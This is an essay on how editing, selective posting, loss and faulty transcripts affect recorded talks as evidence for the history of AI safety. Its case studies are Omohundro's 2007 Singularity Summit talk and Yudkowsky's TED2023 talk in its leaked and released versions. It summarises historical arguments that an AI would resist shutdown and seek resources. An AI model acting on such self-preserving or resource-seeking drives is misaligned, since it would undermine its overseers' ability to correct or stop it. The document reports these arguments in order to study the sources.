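# Recorded talks as evidence for the history of AI safety: editing, selective posting, loss and faulty transcripts

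## How a talk becomes a historical source

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. It covers both systems already in use and the possibility that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. For years the field was small, and its members often presented ideas in talks before finishing a paper, or without ever writing one. Recordings also preserve things that print leaves out, such as a speaker's emphasis, the tone of a warning or a question from the audience. Historians of the field therefore rely on recorded talks, meaning audio or video of lectures, panels and stage interviews.

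The version of a recorded talk that a viewer finds years later depends on many decisions by other people. Somebody invited the speaker, ran the camera, cut the footage, chose to publish it and kept the website going, and material could be lost at each step.

### One talk, from invitation to quotation

On 9 September 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would pursue its goals more and more rationally, and that almost any goal would then give it four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Even a chess program, he argued, would try to stop people switching it off, though its programmer had never thought of this. The talk is easy to trace because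 Omohundro kept notes on his website as the recording went online.

Organisers choose who speaks, so the record leaves out the views of people they passed over. Omohundro sat on the advisory board of the organiser, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Speakers then prepare their talks and drop whatever won't fit the slot. Omohundro told his audience that a paper contained the full argument and a mathematical appendix. Speakers cut more during the talk if time runs short, as Omohundro said he was doing when he reached the question of how these systems would redesign their own hardware.

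The next step is recording the talk. A camera trained on the stage misses most of the room, including who was there, how they reacted and what someone asked without a microphone. Even the size of the audience at the 2007 Singularity Summit is uncertain. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Omohundro (2007) put it at about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets, while the journalist Ronald Bailey reported "600 or so" in an article for *Reason*, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets* (Bailey, 2007).

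Editing can remove passages or separate a talk from the discussion that followed. By 1 October, Omohundro could link to audio of his talk and to a separate recording of the question session he shared with another speaker, Peter Voss. He wrote that edited video would follow soon. The publisher then decides whether and when to post a recording. Boing Boing (2007) reported the full video and audio of the 2006 Summit as news in May of the following year. After the 2009 Summit, a blog at The New Atlantis reported that most of the videos had been posted but a few were still missing.

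A posted recording depends on the site or platform that hosts it. If the host changes its addresses or deletes the file, the date and description can be lost along with the video. Omohundro's October links pointed to audio of both his talk and the session with Voss. In the later index on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, his talk has a transcript tag but no audio tag, and the session with Voss has an audio tag but no transcript tag. The index does not explain the difference, and a missing tag is only weak evidence that the file is gone.

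Transcription removes voice and timing, and sometimes words. Drew Reynolds transcribed the Summit talk, and Omohundro posted the transcript on 29 October with photographs and the original slides. The transcript has hardly any hesitations, so somebody probably tidied it, but a few slips remain. One sentence refers to the "DMS IV" criteria for psychiatric diagnosis instead of DSM-IV, and the text alone doesn't show whether Omohundro misspoke or Reynolds mistyped.

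A worse hazard is that a transcript can fail to show who is speaking. Six weeks after the Summit, Omohundro spoke at a Stanford University colloquium, and Reynolds filmed the talk, edited the video and transcribed it. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), the transcript Omohundro posted, has a remark about malware on two out of three personal computers as a separate paragraph, with no speaker named. The remark evidently came from someone in the audience, because the next paragraph begins with a reply to it. A hurried reader would attribute it to Omohundro.

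Volunteers transcribed many of the other Summit talks, and their messages survive under a forum index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. One volunteer had reworded a video of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to almost a third of its length, arguing that speech is a clumsy way to convey written information. The result is a summary, and anyone who took it for a transcript would attribute the volunteer's wording to Bostrom. Another volunteer had emailed finished texts to the organisers and could not find out what had happened to them.

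Searches miss talks that have no text or are mislabeled. The same forum index attributes a 2007 talk called "Superstition and Forgetfulness" to Wendell Wallach. MIRI attributes it to Sam Adams and credits Wallach with a different talk, which the forum index lacks, so someone most likely merged two entries. Searching the index for Adams's name would not find his lecture. Readers also reported three broken links and asked about two missing 2011 talks, which the compiler then added.

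The last step is quotation, where a writer who takes a single sentence leaves out its qualifications. Omohundro's most quotable line, the fear that an AI would act "like an obsessive paranoid sociopath", sounds like a flat prediction out of context. He was describing three of the drives and went on to say that the fourth, creativity, pushes in a much more human direction. He had also said earlier that a system need not follow the drives if its explicit goals contradict them, though this would have an economic cost.

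### The questions historians ask of a source

Historians test evidence with an established method called source criticism, which they associate with the nineteenth-century German historian Leopold von Ranke. Stefania Scagliola, in the University of Luxembourg's *Digital Source Criticism in the 21st century* (2017), divides it into external criticism, which covers how a source came about and whether it is authentic, and internal criticism, which covers its value as evidence for the question being studied. The media historian Andreas Fickers reduces the method to five questions: who made the source, what kind of document it is, where it was made and distributed, when, and why. In *Towards A New Digital Historicism* (2012), he complained that very few of the old television clips on YouTube came with the information needed to answer these questions, and that scholars were showing such clips at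 conferences anyway.

Recorded talks are often better labelled than old television, since the title usually names the speaker and the event. It can still be hard to establish who made a recording and for whom. The speaker, the camera operator, the editor and the uploader may be four people with different aims. There are also at least two audiences, the people in the hall and the later viewers online, and a speaker who knows that reporters are present may already be addressing the later viewers.

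Dating a source needs particular care, because a page and its contents can have different dates. In February 2009 Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro's website, linked to an interview that the Singularity Institute had conducted in October 2007. The page for the paper behind the Summit talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), is dated 5 October 2007, but the file it links to was revised on 21 January 2008. The wording may match what Omohundro thought in September 2007, but a historian could not prove that from this file. Transcripts can also change. The transcript of a 2012 Summit lecture by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, *Who's Afraid of First Movers* (Vinge, 2012), names its two transcribers, which is good practice, but it is in an online document that updates automatically every five minutes, so a careful user would save a dated copy.

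Historians can check whether a recording is complete by comparing it with something outside it, such as the published list of sessions, the slides, a reporter's account, or another recording or cut of the same talk. Its running time will not settle the question, since a smooth cut leaves no gap. Fickers calls such independent records "parallel traditions" and treats the search for them as a basic duty. One may exist for Omohundro's Stanford lecture. Chartable's *Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Computation* (2007) lists the lecture as an episode in the colloquium's podcast series, separate from the video that Reynolds made. Historians could use the podcast and the video to check each other only if the podcast came from a different microphone and did not reuse Reynolds's sound.

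Authenticity used to mean finding the original document, but Fickers (2021), drawing on the scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum, explains in *Authenticity* that this hardly makes sense with digital files. The machine makes a fresh copy every time someone opens or stores a file, and what appears on the screen depends on layers of software and hardware. Provenance and credibility matter as much as before. In an interview for *Research trends*, published by Luxembourg's national research fund (FNR), Fickers advised historians to ask instead about the integrity of the data, including how someone encoded, indexed and labelled it. For a conference video, historians can check whether the organiser posted the file or a stranger re-uploaded it, whether the sound matches the slides, and whether two copies run to the same length.

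Fickers also warns that moving pictures with their original sound produce a "reality effect" and have a greater power of suggestion than a written description. People who would question a printed extract may accept an edited video as the event itself.

Historians of older recordings are used to asking how a source reached its present user. The teaching module *David Boder*, by Scagliola and Garcia Martin (2018), follows interviews about the Holocaust that Boder made on a wire recorder in 1946 and that reached the web in digital form in 2009. It warns that so many steps come between the recording and the screen that historians can lose touch with the original context. A conference talk also goes through many steps, though over months instead of decades. Material of this kind will become more important. Milligan, in *History in the Age of Abundance*, counts videos, along with old websites and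 social media, among the records that anyone writing about the 1990s and after will have to use.

### The main collections

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of recordings. One belongs to TED, a conference organisation that has put short talks online for free since 2006 and edits them before release. Only a tiny share of its talks are about AI risk, but TED talks have reached far more people than specialist lectures have.

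The Singularity Summits ran from 2006 to 2012. MIRI founded them with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. They were held first at Stanford and then elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area, except in 2009 and 2011, when they were in New York. MIRI describes a typical Summit as two days with about 25 speakers. The subjects ranged well beyond AI safety, to personal genomics, ageing, robotics and the economics of stagnation, and the speakers included sceptics as well as believers. The talks are probably the richest single collection for the early history of AI safety, since Bostrom, Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky all appear in it years before the subject became fashionable.

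Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading concern. Its main conference series is EA Global. A forum guide, *Where to find EA-related videos*, lists one YouTube channel for talks from before about 2016 and another for later ones, though its compiler qualifies this division with "I think". Someone who searches only the current channel will miss the early talks. By July 2021, another forum member had assembled a spreadsheet of more than 1,900 videos related to the movement.

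University recordings are more scattered. The same guide lists channels for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Relevant talks also appear in ordinary departmental series. Omohundro's Stanford lecture was part of a general computing colloquium whose podcast also carried a talk on the then-new Android phone software, so a historian looking only at specialist institutes would miss it.

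### Three kinds of claim

A historian may want to use these recordings to show that someone had expressed an idea by a certain date, that many people were expressing it, or that nobody was. These three claims require very different amounts of evidence.

One authentic, securely dated recording is enough to show that someone had made an argument by a given date. Omohundro's talk shows that by September 2007 a speaker had argued in public that an AI with a harmless goal would resist being switched off. If only the transcript had survived, with its posting date of 29 October, it would support the same claim with a date seven weeks later. Losing every other talk from that year would not weaken this evidence. However, the same argument could have been made earlier in a talk that is now lost, so the oldest surviving recording gives only the latest possible date for an idea's first appearance.

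Claims about how common an argument was depend on the whole set of talks and how they were selected. Suppose that a third of the surviving videos from some year mention a danger. That figure describes the talks that organisers invited, posted and kept online. It describes the wider debate only if the missing talks resembled the surviving ones, and there are reasons to doubt that. For example, an organiser may invite its own advisers to speak. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, and adding more videos selected in the same way does not correct it.

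The hardest claim to support is that nobody said something, because it requires a complete record of every relevant talk. A listener with an uncut recording can establish that a speaker never raised a subject in a single lecture, but this soon becomes impractical for a whole conference. For example, a keyword search of the transcripts from the 2007 Summit could find no challenge to Omohundro's four drives even if someone there had disputed every step of his argument. The transcript of his talk contains no audience questions, and the session where he and Voss took questions has an audio tag but no transcript tag in MIRI's index.

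## What TED says about how it edits talks

Video editors know what they took out, so their own accounts are a good place to look for the effects of editing. TED's staff have described their methods in some detail, mostly to other video editors and to people organising similar events. TED also publishes instructions for TEDx events, which are local conferences run by volunteers under TED's licence.

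TED's plainest promise about editing appears in *How To Do Ted Talk*, a page of copied text at the web address of This Old House, a home-improvement company. A passage in TED's voice describes the editing as light but careful. According to the passage, editors trim the small talk at the start and cut ums and uhs when there are too many, but they promise not to "distort the speaker's meaning". We can't tell from this copy when TED made the promise or whether TED still stands by it. The passage is probably genuine, because its details fit what TED's head of video told a trade magazine in 2014, including that an editor spends a full day on an 18-minute talk.

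### Coaching and scripts

Much of the shaping of a TED talk happens before filming. In *How we prepare speakers and select talks*, June Cohen, executive producer of TED Media, and Emily McManus, editor of TED's website, described TED's process to TEDx organisers. Cohen said that TED always held a call with speakers before the conference to discuss what they planned to say. Organisers could also ask for an outline, slides or a rehearsal, but she warned that speakers who had to do everything would end up "exhausted and resentful". She compared the coach to an editor shaping a story with a writer, or a director drawing a performance out of an actor.

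Some of this coaching affects content. Cohen said academics learn to give impersonal talks, and that TED works to bring out a personal narrative because such narratives appeal to people with no prior interest in the subject. Coaches also point out jargon, tell speakers frankly when an introduction isn't working and suggest a replacement. One of Cohen's colleagues watched for when a speaker's eyes lit up, and took that as a sign of what the talk should be about. So if an AI researcher sounds more emotional at TED than in print, the reason may be coaching rather than a change of mind.

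Speakers may welcome the help. Snyder (2012), in *Notes on Preparing for TED Global*, called the process "intellectually invaluable" because it taught her to find the most important message in her work and present it briefly. This helps the audience, but a talk built around one message has little room for the speaker's other views. If a qualification appears in someone's papers but not in their TED talk, the most likely reason is lack of time.

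TEDx speakers usually work from a script. TEDxBend's *TEDx Speaker Guide* puts writing an outline and script before making slides and rehearsing. TED asks organisers to check the script's facts, which it says usually takes between 2 and 12 hours. It suggests they try "many" or "often" in place of "most" or "always", and consider whether "because" should be "is associated with". It also advises them to ask speakers to state how far along their research is and to acknowledge some weaknesses in their idea.

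This is sensible advice, but it makes it harder to tell how certain a speaker was. If TEDx speakers sounded more cautious about AI over some period, they may have changed their minds, or organisers may have started applying the checklist more strictly. A historian would need drafts or correspondence to tell which.

### From eight cameras to one video

Michael Glass, TED's director of film and video, described the next stage in October 2014. StudioDaily's *A Shift to FCPX Keeps the Virally Famous Talks in Constant Rotation* is mostly about TED's move to new editing software, but Glass also explained the whole workflow in it. His crew filmed with about eight cameras, occasionally as few as four, and recorded each camera separately. They then loaded a whole session of five to seven talks into shared storage and split it into individual talks.

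Each editor received footage with notes from TED's curators, who act as producers, and from the speakers. Through their notes, speakers could reconsider a talk after giving it. If a speaker regretted a sentence and asked the editor to drop it, the video might leave out something the audience heard.

The editor started from the first frame and chose among the cameras throughout, as if cutting a short film. Glass estimated that editing took eight to twelve hours per talk, which is roughly 27 to 40 minutes of work for each minute of an 18-minute talk. Those hours could still be consistent with "light" editing, because most of them may well be spent on the pictures. Eight cameras running for 18 minutes produce almost two and a half hours of footage, and an editor could spend a day choosing angles without removing a word.

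For some talks the team made what Glass called a "sprint version", for which somebody ran with hard drives from the production truck to the editing room so that a cut was ready the next morning. Other talks sat for four months before anyone began editing them. During that delay, events or other people's reactions could influence a speaker's edit notes. So although the words date from the event, the decision about which ones to keep may have been made months later.

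Glass said that editors removed opening thanks and references to the previous speaker because a strong start has "a big impact", and that viewers would rarely see the introduction a speaker gave at the live event. Editors also cut spilled water, ums and ers, and moments when a speaker got "hung up on a detail".

They also changed slides, which Glass told StudioDaily they did "sometimes", to make the slides clearer and more dynamic. FCP Cafe's *TED Cuts in FCPX?*, a podcast interview from the same year, describes the team as "frequently" changing the slides on the screen behind the speaker. The reasons given are that the projection was too dim, that the team wanted to split a slide into parts and animate it, or that they were taking a shot from elsewhere. The podcast's machine-made transcript has its sentences out of order, so linking these reasons to the slides takes some inference, but they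 fit nothing else in the conversation nearly as well.

Unlike a deleted "um", a replaced slide can mislead viewers about what the audience saw. Someone who sees a chart of computing power behind a speaker will assume that the chart was there during the talk. If the editors redrew it from the speaker's file, the numbers are probably unchanged, and brightening a dim projection might even show more accurately what the speaker intended. But a historian can't confirm from the video alone that a particular label or figure was on the screen that day, and would want the original slides or a photograph from the hall.

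According to the podcast, TED also recorded a live feed of the talks. A director at the event produced it by switching between cameras for attendees outside the theatre and people streaming the conference. Nobody can cut a stumble out of a live feed, so that recording would be the ideal check on the finished video. TED preferred to edit from scratch partly because talks edited that way drew more traffic over time.

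Copies of a talk can differ slightly even if no one recut it. According to the podcast, TED's software added the speaker's name and the event's place and date from a database when it prepared the file for each platform. Some platforms did not allow a caption with a web link, so their files left out that caption.

### How editors hide a cut

Removing a word from a recording normally leaves a visible jump, because the speaker's head and hands are in slightly different positions before and after the cut. TED's editors avoid the jump by switching to another camera at that point. Kari Mulholland, then a TED video editor, said in *10 tips for editing video* that "we strive to keep our edits invisible." She illustrated the point by cutting a short excerpt badly, with random changes of angle, and then cutting it well.

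She hides the join by cutting during a gesture. According to the copy of her tip in *Video Editing Tips From TED Talk* (supermaxu, 2014), the viewer watches a movement begin in one shot and finish in the next, and "the completion of the gesture masks the edit". An extract on Pearltrees, a site where people save web pages, includes her demonstration, in which she removed an "um" by cutting between two shots at a busy moment.

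Camera changes don't show viewers where editors removed words, because they constantly switch cameras for other reasons. But a long stretch from one camera, with the speaker's mouth in view, is fairly good evidence that nobody removed anything from that stretch, at least in videos made before software could smooth over a join. When a slide fills the frame, editors could have cut words without leaving any visible sign.

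Mulholland also recommended using more close-ups and medium shots than wide shots, because viewers want to see faces. Online viewers therefore see the speaker better than most people in the hall did, but they see less of the hall. According to a summary on the blog Public Noises, the journalist Nathan Heller wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that TED filmed with eight cameras and edited the footage into an almost entirely different experience from being there. Heller, who did not work for TED, gave the same number of cameras as Glass did two years later.

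### What TED asks of TEDx organisers

Glass's account covers only the events that TED itself produces. TEDx organisers film and edit their own talks, so a historian has to check which kind of event a video comes from before applying his account to it. TED gives TEDx organisers similar instructions, however. TED's *Video editing* tells them to remove opening salutations, begin with "the most engaging opening line possible", and use mainly medium close-ups. It also reminds them to make each talk stand alone, because they are not editing an entire event. TED's *Video prep + production* asks for at least two cameras, each on a different size of shot "for ease of editing".

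Organisers can also cut for content. If a speaker departs from the approved script, TED suggests that organisers consider editing the video "to remove concerning sections" or adding text for context. In guidance hosted on the TEDxLinz website, TED offers to advise organisers on whether they can edit out a small part of a talk that breaks the rules. Unlike the removal of an "um", these cuts take out statements that TED or the organiser considered unsupported or improper, and those could be the passages that matter most for a history of disputed claims about AI. TED's reasons may be good, but a viewer of the finished video would have no way to know that the claim had been made.

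Several other rules make such cuts hard to detect. TED requires speakers to sign a release that gives TED and others the right to edit the video. It bars the press from filming talks and allows only the designated crew to film inside the theatre. Organisers must send speakers a link rather than the video file. These rules leave few independent recordings to check a video against. However, TED lets organisers webcast an event, so a viewer's copy of the webcast might preserve material cut from the edited video.

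### Versions with a synthetic voice and face

Since 2024 TED has also published talks that software has dubbed into other languages. Batt, who leads the dubbing at TED, described the process in *Voices Without Borders*. A system from the company Panjaya analyses the speaker's voice and produces a similar one in the new language, a translation model supplies the words, and a third step changes the speaker's mouth movements to match. TED began with audiences in Brazil, France, Germany, Spain and Italy. It listed 13 languages by November 2025, and Batt wrote of plans for more than 20 languages and 5,000 talks.

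These versions alter a talk far more than an editor's cuts do. In Localization Today's *Preserving Voice* (2025), Panjaya's chief executive, Guy Piecarz, called the output "a reshoot". A German translation may differ in length from the English by about 30 per cent, he said, so the system has to re-time the speech. It then alters the speaker's face and the faces on any large screens behind the stage. Human translators review the result. Slator reported from a talk by Batt that they can change the text, add pauses and alter the speaker's pitch.

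TED says that its dubbing preserves "the speaker's tone and intent". According to Batt, one speaker said of an early attempt, "It just doesn't sound like me". She also told Localization Today that the software had sometimes invented material or distorted meaning before translators corrected it. TED requires the speaker's consent and labels the dubbed versions. Consent to dubbing doesn't mean that the speaker has checked the translation, and few speakers could check 13 translations.

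A dubbed talk is useful evidence of what TED's audience in Brazil or Germany heard, but not of the speaker's exact words, pauses or tone. It can mislead historians if its label is lost, for example when someone re-uploads a short clip. A journalist might quote the Portuguese, another writer might translate it back into English, and a speaker who said that AI "could" escape control might end up on record as saying that it "will".

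### Does the meaning survive?

TED's editing does little to weaken a talk as evidence that someone made an argument in public by a certain date. Glass described deleting words and did not mention adding any, so an argument in the edited soundtrack of an English talk was almost certainly made on stage. Cutting thanks to the organisers or a verbal slip usually removes nothing important. If Omohundro had said "DMS IV" at TED, for example, an editor might have removed it and left his argument intact.

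Glass named references to the previous speaker among the first things to cut. Editors see them as clutter because someone watching a single talk online won't know what they refer to, but they are among the best evidence that people in a field were listening to one another. If a speaker opened by disputing the previous speaker's optimism about intelligent machines and TED cut the opening, the two videos would look like unrelated lectures. TEDx videos contain even less exchange between people, because TED forbids panels and audience questions on the stage. People who rely on these videos will therefore underestimate how much the speakers argued.

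Hesitation is harder to judge. Most ums mean nothing, and a transcript is easier to read without them, but an um just before a number or a prediction may show that the speaker is unsure. If someone says that human-level AI is "twenty, um, maybe thirty years" away, cutting the "um" does no damage, but cutting the phrase to "thirty years" turns a tentative guess into a forecast. An editor could describe either cut as removing a stumble. A historian can safely quote such a talk for what the speaker predicted, but should be wary of using its fluency as evidence of the speaker's confidence.

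The same is true of self-correction. Only the corrected figure matters when a speaker misreads a number and fixes it, but when a speaker makes a sweeping claim and then retreats from it, the retreat is part of the argument and the order matters. Glass's description doesn't distinguish between these cases, and an editor working from the speaker's own notes would have a good reason to keep only the final wording.

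Audience reactions are the least trustworthy part of an edited talk. Historians might want to know whether a crowd laughed at a warning about AI or went quiet, because that would show how strange the idea seemed. Laughter in the soundtrack is reasonable evidence if there is no cut nearby. A shot of smiling faces is much weaker evidence, since an editor can take it from another moment. In *ACE YOUR TED TALK DELIVERY*, Devin Marks, who sells speaking coaching, tells clients that TEDx editors place audience shots over cuts in the sound like a "BandAid". Given that commercial interest, this is only slight evidence of how often editors do this, but the method is consistent with Mulholland's advice on hiding edits.

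Glass made a weaker claim than the promise about meaning. He called the editing "a tricky line to walk" and said that, "nine times out of ten", removing stumbles does not change the overall feel of what a speaker is trying to convey. "Nine times out of ten" is an idiom, not a measurement, and feel is a looser standard than meaning. Still, the man in charge was admitting that some cuts make a difference.

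Admissions like that one, or the remarks about replaced slides, are more credible than his assurance that the editors strike the balance well, because he had no obvious reason to invent them. But he was describing the usual practice of a team that edited between 50 and 100 videos a month, so his account doesn't show whether an editor removed a sentence from a particular talk. It is also weaker evidence for talks filmed many years later, after staff and tools had changed. Finding an actual cut requires comparing two versions of a talk, which is possible for Yudkowsky's 2023 talk.

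An edited video occasionally contains a clue to how TED edits. Say It Like Native, a site that collects lines from subtitles, quotes TED's 2025 stage interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. After apologising to Altman for misremembering something, the interviewer says, "We can edit that out of the thing if you really want to." The offer may have been a joke, and the line is still in the published video. If TED had made the cut, it would probably have removed the offer too, so viewers see only the offers that were not taken up.

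## One talk in several versions

TED2023, TED's main conference that year, ran in Vancouver from 17 to 21 April 2023. Its second session was about AI, and one of the speakers was Yudkowsky, who had been working on the dangers of superhuman AI for about two decades. People outside the conference first saw his talk in a recording that leaked early, and then in the video TED released in July. Historians rarely have two versions of the same TED talk. The history of this one is useful even before the versions are compared, because the circumstances around the talk changed so much.

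### How the talk reached the public

TED invited Yudkowsky at the last minute. He opened by telling the audience that he had learned only on Friday that he needed to be there, and that he had six minutes and no slides. People in the hall also describe a late invitation but differ on the details. MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* reports that Anderson, the head of TED, told the audience that TED had invited the next speaker just days before, to add a more urgent voice. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) described Yudkowsky as "a very late add". VC Cafe (2023), an investor's blog, said he was invited a week before the conference and read the talk from his phone.

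Yudkowsky's own account is the best evidence here, but its "Friday" can't be dated without the date of the talk. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (19 April 2023) places the session on Tuesday in one sentence and on Monday in another. Yudkowsky tweeted about giving a TED talk on Tuesday 18 April, so the Friday was probably the 14th. Using the dates of the online copies would instead give 5 May or 7 July.

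With only four days, Yudkowsky had little time for the calls, outlines and rehearsals that TED speakers usually go through. One viewer of the early copy thought TED's coaching and editing had made this talk better than his other appearances. The short format may well have helped, but Yudkowsky probably missed most of the process that the viewer credited.

TED first put a live recording behind a paywall on its conference website. By 7 May a recording had also appeared on the YouTube channel of TEDxKanke, a TEDx group in India, as "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence". That day bayesed (2023), in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote on an online forum that "a random TEDx channel" had published the talk early, and linked to a tweet in which Yudkowsky had noticed the same thing. Another forum user later wrote that this was the live recording, probably uploaded by accident. The video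 then became private, but a copy remained on a file-sharing site.

TED released its own video on 11 July, twelve weeks after the talk, as *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Other talks from the session came out sooner. VC Cafe embedded the one by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, a couple of weeks after the conference, and TED dates the release of the one by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, to May. People who followed the session through TED's releases therefore heard from OpenAI months before they heard from OpenAI's harshest critic on the programme. The order may mean nothing, since Glass had said years earlier that some talks waited four months for an editor.

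### Title, channel and date

The two titles give opposite impressions. "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence" sounds enthusiastic, and a researcher who sorted talks by title would probably count Yudkowsky among the optimists. The description that forum readers copied from the early upload was a short biography that did not mention Vancouver or April. TED's title is much closer to the subject of the talk, but it is a question, and in TED's description superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all". Both are more tentative than Yudkowsky, who told the audience he expected that "we all just die".

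The channel also led people to mistake the talk for a TEDx talk. Many viewers think less of TEDx events than of TED's own conference. One forum reader had thought this was perhaps the worst TEDx talk they had ever seen. Another posted a correction saying it was a TEDx talk, then withdrew it. Both were readers of a forum Yudkowsky had founded, so people who didn't know his work were probably even more likely to make the mistake.

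A third reader worked out where the talk came from by finding Yudkowsky's name on the TED2023 programme and matching the conference dates to his tweet. The same reader noticed that TEDxKanke, in India, had recently held an AI session, after Yudkowsky's talk. A historian who found only the YouTube copy and the TEDxKanke programme could therefore have wrongly concluded that he spoke there. The error would matter to anyone asking how seriously people took Yudkowsky in the spring of 2023. TED had added him to its main stage at short notice, in front of about 1,800 people, and the wrong label makes this look like an appearance at a small local event.

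Splitting the session into separate videos also hides the order of the talks from anyone who watches only one. According to Cool Hunting's report, Yudkowsky spoke after Marcus, who wanted global oversight of AI, and before Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, who wanted technology companies to work more closely with the US government on defence. The audience therefore heard a call to ban the largest AI projects followed directly by a call to build military AI faster than America's rivals.

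### Comparing the words

No one appears to have published a word-by-word comparison of the early copy with TED's transcript. A researcher could do the work in an afternoon by playing the two soundtracks together, aligned at Yudkowsky's first word. If the voices stay in step to the end, neither version has a cut in the speech that the other lacks. If one copy runs four seconds ahead from some point onwards, an editor probably cut about four seconds from it there, and the longer copy still has them. The researcher would need to compare the camera angles first, because if both copies change camera at exactly the same moments, they probably come from the same edit, and matching soundtracks would then be little evidence that the speech is uncut.

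Quotations reported by people in the hall offer a rougher check. Yudkowsky was quoted by Axios, MediaPost, Cool Hunting and Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, an essay about attending the conference. After the July release, a forum user transcribed the talk with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and posted the text. Each of the four reports has at least one quotation that differs from this transcript.

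| Report | Quotation in the report | Transcript of the released talk |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "I suspect we could figure out with unlimited time" | "I expect we could figure it out with unlimited time" |
| MediaPost | "I think we all end up dead" | "because everyone is already dead" |
| Cool Hunting | "not remotely approaching this issue with the gravitas we need" | "not approaching this issue with remotely the level of seriousness that would be required" |
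| Leberecht | "We're all going to die" | "we are all going to die", after a clause beginning with "if" |

Most of these differences look like hurried note-taking. "Gravitas" and "seriousness" mean nearly the same thing, and the writer probably rebuilt the sentence from memory. MediaPost's line about ending up dead may be a paraphrase or a sentence that TED cut, so it is one of the first lines to check in the early copy. Leberecht left out the condition in Yudkowsky's statement, which in the transcript is that everyone will die "if we actually try to do this in real life". The omission doesn't misrepresent Yudkowsky's view, though, since he made the same prediction without the condition a minute or so later.

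The difference between "suspect" and "expect" is harder to explain. MediaPost also has "suspect", the more tentative word about whether people could ever solve the problem. TED's editors probably didn't cause the difference, because cutting a soundtrack doesn't turn one word into another. Whisper may have transcribed the word wrongly, which anyone can check by listening to the July video.

Two reporters who agree would normally be more believable than one piece of software, but these two may not be independent. MediaPost and VC Cafe both wrote that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all", the phrase TED used in its July description, and both then said that people may realise it too late. The most likely explanation is that both writers worked from a summary TED gave out during the conference. If Axios and MediaPost took their quotation from that summary, they should be counted as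 a single source.

In comments, people who had watched the early copy mentioned uneasy laughter and a standing ovation, and people discussing the July video also mentioned laughter and a standing audience. TED evidently kept the crowd's reaction, at least in outline. Commenters disagreed about whether people were laughing from nerves or at Yudkowsky's jokes.

### The questions at the end

The forum transcript ends with Yudkowsky thanking the audience for coming to his "brief TED talk". The video continues with questions from the host, almost certainly Anderson, but the transcript reads as if the event ended there. TED gives the running time as 10 minutes 32 seconds, and a forum reader found that the questions start at 5:42, so they fill nearly five minutes, or about 46 per cent of the video.

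TED's podcast description of the talk does not mention this, whereas its description of Marcus (2023), *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, ends with a note that a question session with Anderson follows. A forum reader posted the missing part of Yudkowsky's appearance as a comment. The text is YouTube's automatic transcript with some tidying, and a few word errors remain. Someone who copied or searched only the main post would miss this part.

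The omission affects the most drastic proposal in the talk. Yudkowsky called for an international coalition to ban large AI training runs, track all sales of GPUs (the chips used for such training) and monitor every data centre. The coalition would have to be willing "to risk a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. He called this his "best bad take" and did not expect it to happen. He had already proposed destroying a "rogue" data centre, in similar language, in the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

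None of the five reports from the conference mentions this proposal. A historian who had only those reports would know that Yudkowsky wanted to stop AI development, but not that he had told a TED audience that governments should risk a war to do so.

The host then asked whether Yudkowsky thought anything was justifiable to prevent the disaster he predicted, or whether he drew a line somewhere. Yudkowsky replied that the task needed states and international agreements, and that force ultimately backs such agreements. He added, "I have not proposed that individuals run out and use violence". He said the "killer argument" against individual violence was that it would not work.

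A careful reader of the shorter text would still see that Yudkowsky was talking about governments, because he refers to a coalition and to conflict between nations. But the text contains nothing about violence by individuals. Since he had asked for "extreme and extraordinary measures", the reader might reasonably conclude that he had left that question open on the TED stage, when he had answered it. A writer who wanted to accuse him of encouraging attacks on AI companies could quote every word of the forum transcript accurately and still mislead people.

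The full version makes him look more moderate in some ways but not in others. In the talk he would use force against a country outside the agreement, but in his answer he said that force also stands behind agreements for the countries that sign them. A forum reader objected that many agreements on trade, climate and nuclear disarmament have no such backing, an objection that makes no sense to someone who has read only the shorter text. Critics could also fairly point out that he gave a practical argument against individual violence but no moral one.

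The question session also contains the only explanation of why an AI would do something that kills people. In the prepared talk, Yudkowsky predicted that a smarter and "uncaring" entity would do so, without saying what it would gain. The host asked why AIs would do this when they have no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would want more and more material. People could die as a side effect, or because the AI wanted to stop them building a rival, or because it used up the chemical energy on Earth. This argument is close to the drive for resources that Omohundro described in 2007. A historian tracing it through transcripts would wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky left it out at TED.

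The early copy may also have included the questions. One commenter on it complained about "squiggle" terminology and nanotechnology. Neither is in the prepared talk, but in his answers Yudkowsky used the example of an AI making "tiny molecular squiggles". He has used such examples for years, so the commenter may have had other appearances in mind.

### Live notes from the 2009 Singularity Summit

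The TED reports were short articles about a whole session or a whole week. Notes written during a single talk are a better check on its video. Bloggers at The New Atlantis posted such notes on talks by Yudkowsky, Peter Thiel and others during the 2009 Singularity Summit. A historian can compare the notes on Yudkowsky's talk with its video and look for anything that appears in only one of them.

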